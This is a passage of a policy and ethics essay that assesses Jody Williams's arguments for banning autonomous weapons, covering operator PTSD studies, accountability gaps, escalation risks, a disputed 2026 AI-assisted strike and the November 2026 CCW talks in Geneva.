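In 2011, Williams described a drone operator who drives peacefully to work, watches his missiles pulverise a target and often other people nearby, and goes home to a normal evening with his wife and children. She attributed the scene to "numerous descriptions" of drone pilots, but expressed no doubt about it.

Her Georgetown article, by contrast, says that many drone pilots are "deeply and negatively affected" by their work and that many leave. It describes an interview in which four former pilots opposed the American reliance on drones. One called an operation he had taken part in "cowardly murder", and another had learned after leaving that he had participated in strikes that killed 1,626 people. Williams writes that autonomous drones would neither resign nor give interviews, so using them would remove an emotional restraint on killing.

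Both pictures can be true of different operators, or of the same operator at different times. But they can't both be typical, and they have different implications for her argument. If distance had already removed the operators' qualms, making weapons autonomous would remove little further restraint.

Studies suggest that most drone operators do not develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In an Air Force study of 1,084 operators, 4.3% reported symptoms of PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% of personnel returning from deployment, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014). Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, compared 2,856 enlisted operators with hundreds of thousands of other enlisted soldiers and found that the operators had a 34% lower rate of new PTSD diagnoses. But the operators were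 also 35% less likely to take a screening test, and those who took it scored about the same as the other soldiers, so some of the gap may reflect missed cases.

Air Force Times cites a 2023 review, led by Norrholm, which found that drone crews generally had more psychiatric symptoms than crews of conventional military aircraft. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to make the same comparison and report by December 2026. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (2024), Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers interviewed 11 people familiar with drone pilots' work, including scholars and military personnel. The interviewees thought that drone pilots do suffer, and that their distance from the battlefield exposes them to more stigma when they admit it.

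This evidence counts against Williams's picture of the untroubled operator, but it supports her later argument only in part. PTSD is a poor measure of conscience, since a person can regret a killing without becoming ill. Crews also suffer for other reasons. An earlier Air Force study, which Campo cites, found that 14% to 26% were emotionally exhausted, mainly because of shift work and long hours. And distress does not always restrain people. Only 4% of Campo's interviewees disliked killing enough to take steps to avoid it, and half of those did so secretly. Others said they would rather not strike again but would if required.

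These findings come mostly from operators who worked in safety. Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026), in *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life*, warn that such findings may not apply to Ukrainians defending their own territory under different conditions. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), nine leading Ukrainian pilots describe their hits as necessary defence, and the newspaper reports that they sleep well. It interviewed them at a competition for top pilots, so they are not a typical sample. But if belief in the cause does protect operators from distress, distress will be greatest in wars that the operators doubt, where a restraint would be most useful.

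The Georgetown argument treats the operators' suffering as a public good. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why young people should have to suffer so that their government will hesitate. The best answer is that anyone who kills ought to find it hard, but this again assumes that a person should make the decision to kill.

### Going to war without risking soldiers

On Democracy Now! in 2012, Williams asked "how much easier" it would be for the United States, which she said already goes to war so easily, to do it again once its soldiers no longer face death on the battlefield. Steve Goose, speaking beside her, added that taking soldiers off the battlefield shifts the burden of war onto civilians.

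Edward Barrett, an ethics professor at the US Naval Academy, made a more careful version of this argument in testimony to Congress, which Williams quoted in 2011. Barrett said that force that put fewer soldiers at risk would make it easier for states to pursue just causes, but could also make them less rigorous in seeking non-violent alternatives. A government that did not fear losing soldiers might intervene to stop a massacre it would otherwise have ignored, or start a war that diplomacy could have prevented. Barrett wanted better information and monitoring for decision-makers. Williams thought this did not go far enough for fully autonomous weapons.

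Her 2011 article contains some evidence that remote weapons make force easier to use. She cites a count of American drone strikes in Pakistan, a country the United States was not at war with, which rose from 9 in 2004–2007 to 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 118 in 2010. She also quotes a newspaper report that contrasts the troop increase in Afghanistan, which followed months of debate, with a campaign in Yemen that began without notice. Both facts fit her claim, but the secrecy of the Yemen campaign could explain the lack of debate on its own, and some of the strikes in Pakistan might have replaced bombing by piloted aircraft. Danger to soldiers also doesn't reliably prevent war, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

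A bigger difficulty is that human operators carried out all of those strikes. A pilot who moves to a base in Nevada is out of danger whether or not he still decides when to fire. So this argument also counts against remotely operated drones, and Williams does not call for a ban on those. Full autonomy would add to the problem mainly by removing the need for large crews, whose members might object.

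Uncrewed weapons could also make a crisis less likely to escalate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If Iran had killed a crew, he would presumably have found it harder to hold back. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that uncrewed weapons can reduce the risk of escalation even if they make it easier to use force in the first place.

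Williams expects the opposite from autonomous weapons. In the Georgetown article, she imagines two commanders sending swarms of autonomous fighter jets against each other, neither knowing how the other's swarm will behave. She thinks such a fight could escalate uncontrollably, perhaps even to the use of nuclear weapons. The Iranian case does not refute this, because Trump had time to change his mind. She quotes the American general Jack Shanahan, who expected parts of a future war to unfold "in microseconds", leaving no time to reconsider. This part of her argument depends on the weapons' autonomy, not only on the absence of a crew.

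Arkin's case for better-behaved robots deals mainly with conduct during war and leaves open whether they would make it easier to go to war. His later essay lists this among the objections but leaves his answer to other writings. The two issues have to be considered together, because robots could reduce the civilian deaths in each war while increasing the number of wars. Nobody knows the size of either effect, but if robots halved the civilian deaths in each war and more than doubled the number of equally large wars, more civilians would die overall.

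### Humans serving technology

Williams often adds that killer robots would reverse the proper relation between people and machines. In 2011 she asked whether Americans wanted a military in which the main function of humans would be "to service autonomous war machines". A year later she predicted on Democracy Now! that humans would serve technology instead of being served by it. By 2019, at a news conference reported by Military Times, she was stating as a principle that machines should serve people.

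This objection makes more sense as a complaint about politics. It is weak if taken literally, because ground crews already service every military aircraft and a robot army would still serve the purposes of the government that sent it. Williams wrote in 2011 that "technology must not be allowed to drive policy," after quoting a participant at a Harvard meeting who said that technology was pushing military doctrine. She also quoted a defence contractor's claim that the US military had "little choice" but to pursue robots, partly because a rival might get them first. If every country reasons that way, they may all end up with weapons that none of them would have chosen. That danger is real, but it applies to many new weapons, and alongside a ban she proposed public debate about which ones to develop.

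## Accountability and the case for a ban

After giving her 2015 example of a drone that picks a whole room as its target, Williams asked, "Who is accountable?" She suggested the man who programmed it or Lockheed Martin, which built it, and told Democracy Now! that nobody could bring the drone itself to trial. She left out whoever had sent it, although moments later she said that a commander would push the buttons to release a swarm of such aircraft. In her Georgetown article, *PART II*, she adds the commander to the list and says that the difficulty of assigning guilt would make it extremely hard to ensure justice, "especially for victims".

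### Four candidates for blame

Williams does not explain why each candidate might escape blame, but the reasons are easy to supply. Anyone who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians is a war criminal. But suppose the drone mistook the room for a command post because of its many radio microphones, a possibility no tester had considered. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on the software years before the war, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes make mistakes, so it would be hard to single out one of them as the culprit.

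The manufacturer cannot go to prison, and victims may struggle to sue it. In the United States, a military contractor generally has a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved the specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

The commander ordered an attack on enemy forces, but the machine chose the room. Yet when Williams asked in 2011 whether a robot that committed war crimes would be "hauled before a military tribunal", she plainly thought the idea absurd. An army could scrap the robot, but that would not make it suffer or deter other robots.

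The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already made a more rigorous version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and commander control what it does, and he argued that it is unfair to punish people for what they cannot control. Nor can the machine be punished, he argued, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing.

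Williams makes a weaker claim about accountability than Sparrow does. She writes that it is "unclear" who would be responsible. A legislature could settle that by naming someone, but Sparrow argues that whoever the law named might be a scapegoat.

### The commander's responsibility

The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied to this kind of argument in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), arguing that people remain responsible for an autonomous weapon even if nobody controls a particular attack. People decide how to program it and whether to use it, and a commander who knew or should have known that it would commit war crimes is accountable for them. In Williams's example, a court could ask how often the drone had misidentified targets in tests, whether civilians were likely to be nearby, and whether the commander could have confined it to a smaller area.

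This reply deals with most of the cases people worry about, but not those in which a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still does something nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody is guilty in those cases, but the same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake, since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. The state may owe the victims compensation in both cases. To show that the robot's error is worse than an accident, Sparrow has to treat it as something like a choice. Williams would find that awkward, because she insists that machines are not moral beings.

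Williams uses her example of opposing swarms mainly to warn about escalation, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the commander is to blame. She told Mitra that there would be "absolutely no way to predict" what happened when the swarms met. Somebody might also hack a swarm and send it elsewhere.

A commander who launches the swarm near a village, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour, is reckless even if he pleads that he had no way of knowing the battle would drift over the village. IHL already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. So unpredictability can make a commander more culpable, and it is also a good reason not to give him the weapon.

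The swarms do create a serious problem of evidence. Investigators would probably need both sides' software to find out why the village burned, and neither army would want to hand over its own. As a result, there might be a guilty person whom no court could identify.

### When people give the orders

Williams's own 2011 article suggests that keeping a human in the loop would not solve all these problems. People selected the targets of the CIA's drone strikes and fired the missiles, yet she found no meaningful accountability for the deaths. The agency kept its target list secret, along with the process for adding names to it. It could also kill people whose names it did not know, on the basis of a "pattern of life" observed from the air. A former CIA lawyer, John Radsan, said that President Bush seemed to have delegated his authority to order a killing to the agency's director, who passed it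 on to the head of its Counterterrorist Center.

Williams also describes the hunt for Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Taliban in Pakistan. It took about sixteen strikes to kill him. The last one, in August 2009, also killed his wife, his mother and several others. By the counts she cites, the strikes killed between 207 and 321 people besides him. She writes that the lack of public accountability stretched from the employees of private contractors up to the president.

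This weakens the accountability argument against killer robots, because governments can evade responsibility without them. A defender of the argument can answer that the government could have held someone responsible in the CIA case but chose not to. Somebody ordered each strike, so a later government or a court could in principle identify that person and ask for reasons. With a fully autonomous weapon, there may be no such person. This answer is sound, but it would bring little comfort to a family in Pakistan who never learned who ordered the strike.

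Emelia Probasco, who operated the Tomahawk missile and the AEGIS missile-defence system as a young servicemember, said in remarks that CSET published that a human in the loop may allow accountability only "in the thin sense" that people know whom to blame. In her view, they should not congratulate themselves on that unless they first made sure the operator was prepared.

She contrasted two ways of using AI to review a target. One system gives a soldier only a verdict on whether an attack would be lawful, which she called "highly problematic". The other helps the soldier find relevant evidence faster and leaves time to consider it. A soldier who approves the strike is formally accountable either way, but only the soldier using the second system has had much chance to judge it.

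A strike on a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, shows that a human decision may leave accountability unsettled. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but its part in this strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played,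 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If a person approved the strike, it was not carried out by a killer robot in Williams's sense, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

### Why a ban

A person could accept all of Williams's moral objections and still prefer better oversight to a treaty. She had already rejected that option in 2011, in response to Edward Barrett's testimony, and she was also impatient with legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and she told Mitra that hearing governments talk about it "makes me want to scream". Her next remark, about the two swarms, suggests a good reason for her frustration, which is that a state that reviews only its own swarm learns little about how that swarm will behave when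 it meets an enemy's.

If it is always wrong to let a machine decide to kill, no amount of oversight could make it right. That supports a ban on using such weapons, but Williams wants to ban their development and production too. *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (Williams, 2015) contains her best argument for this. Williams warned that fielding killer robots would create "military necessity where none yet exists". No army had them, she wrote, so no army could claim to need them. Once one army had them, its rivals would need them to keep up, and an arms race would follow. In the version for Vice, she added that the real "need" was for continued military dominance, and that arms companies with billions of dollars in contracts were pushing for more.

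Williams is probably right that rivals would copy the weapons, but armies could want them for other reasons. A drone that can finish an attack alone is useful if an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot, even if the enemy has no similar weapon.

Opponents of a ban have also told Williams that killer robots are inevitable. She replies that the word is meant to discourage people, since nobody bothers to resist what is bound to happen. In her view, the robots would become inevitable only if everyone who thought them wrong did nothing. This is a fair answer to fatalism, though it does not show that resistance will succeed.

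Others told the CCW that a ban was premature because the technology was complex. Williams answered in 2015 that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why nuclear weapons should be banned. She also noticed that some of the states asking for more time were leading the development of autonomous weapons. Her analogy works well for the moral objection, which requires no engineering knowledge, but is less useful for drafting a treaty, because negotiators have to decide which sensors, time limits and targets to allow.

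Williams also suspected that governments disputed the definition to stall, and she had a point. By November 2026, the final arguments in Geneva were about whether to "negotiate" at all and whether the result would be binding.

### The weapons in use in 2026

Williams's case for a pre-emptive ban relied on her 2015 statement that no military had fielded killer robots. Armies have since used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Foulkes reported on 16 November that humans still remotely controlled the weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, but that some experts thought weapons able to choose their targets and decide to kill were months away. Campaigners, however, say that armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot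 hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a drone that a person aims and that then steers itself into the target could be classed as autonomous or not. Williams hoped for a treaty before armies had any reason to want such weapons. It is too late for that, though a treaty could still come before they are common.

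### Three precedents

Williams's example of a successful pre-emptive ban is the CCW's 1995 prohibition of blinding lasers, which came before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Her other two precedents, landmines and cluster munitions, were in wide use before treaties banned them in 1997 and 2008. She told Mitra that both of these bans succeeded because supporters negotiated them outside the UN.

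The precedents support different parts of her plan. The laser ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance, but they did so by consensus. The other two treaties show that willing states can go ahead without the rest, but they did so only after the weapons had killed and maimed many people. A killer robot treaty would now have to be both pre-emptive and negotiated over the objections of major powers, and none of the three precedents was both.

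Killer robots are also harder to ban than blinding lasers. An army that gave up the lasers lost one kind of weapon, but autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to drones, tanks and ships, sometimes by changing the software.

### Humanity and public conscience

Some advocates of a ban think existing law supports one. They rely on the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899 to break a deadlock between great and lesser powers over the rights of occupying armies. In its modern form, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. It appears in the preamble to the CCW.

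In its 2018 report, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate both principles. It said they would offend humanity because they lack compassion and disregard human dignity, and that widespread opposition showed they offended the public conscience.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Others think that humanity and conscience are independent standards, so a weapon that violates either is already illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view and used the two standards to interpret other rules whose meaning was in doubt. Only the second reading would outlaw killer robots directly, and a state that wanted them would adopt another, so the clause is more useful as an argument for a treaty than as a substitute for one.

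Williams does not mention the clause in her Georgetown article, but she cites the sort of evidence that its supporters use, including calls for a ban from 30 countries, the UN secretary-general, 4,500 AI experts and 26 peace laureates. She also cites an international poll, commissioned by the campaign, in which she says 61% of respondents supported a ban. The figure matches an Ipsos survey of December 2018, in which 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons in war, 22% supported it and the rest were unsure. Opposing a weapon's use is close to wanting a ban, but someone could oppose its use and still distrust a treaty that rivals might break.

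Public opinion also depends on how the question is asked. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops. Their initial moral objection may still be right, but polls cannot establish that.

### Geneva, November 2026

In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly urged states to use the CCW's upcoming Review Conference, which the ICRC text called "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding treaty. Williams had given up on that path years earlier. She told Mitra that consensus "really means dictatorship by one", and wrote in the Georgetown article that a single country could stop negotiations before they started.

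Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to Stanciuc. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the changing drafts is specific. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

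The 128 member states agreed on 21 November that a group of government experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus. They will decide later whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the deal as a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

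| State | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing IHL already governs the weapons; refused to "negotiate" |
| United States | Voluntary norms; proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Israel | Opposed legally binding rules |
| UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
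| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Led the push for a binding protocol |

During the week, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a binding instrument. According to JURIST, the 98 included states that were merely open to negotiating one. Even so, a large majority wanted a stronger outcome than it got. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reports that the previous Review Conference, in 2021, also failed after Russian and American opposition.

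All this supports Williams's view of the CCW, though her claim that consensus will "never" deal with these weapons in any meaningful way is too strong, since consensus produced the laser ban she admires. Consensus seems to work when no powerful state badly wants the weapon, which is not the case here.

Moving negotiations out of the CCW would remove the veto, but the states that oppose a ban would still oppose it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet Foulkes notes that over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles. Williams can reasonably hope that a new treaty would also shame states that don't join. I expect the effect to be weaker this time, because the big military powers are investing heavily in autonomy.

 

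In the meantime, she recommends national moratoria and domestic bans, which need nobody else's consent.

### What the treaty would prohibit

The campaign's aim has also moved away from Williams's. She wanted fully autonomous weapons "banned outright". The campaign now seeks new international law "to ensure human control over force" (Stop Killer Robots, *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*), and would prohibit some systems and regulate others. Similarly, the president of the ICRC has said that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly or are unpredictable, and restrict the design and use of all others.

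The two approaches agree about a machine that targets individual people but differ over one that targets tanks. Under the ICRC's scheme, a predictable anti-tank weapon could be legal within limits, since it targets a vehicle. But the crew would die without anyone having decided to kill them, which is what Williams objects to. The same difficulty arises in her own example, because the drone's target at The Hague was a room rather than a person.
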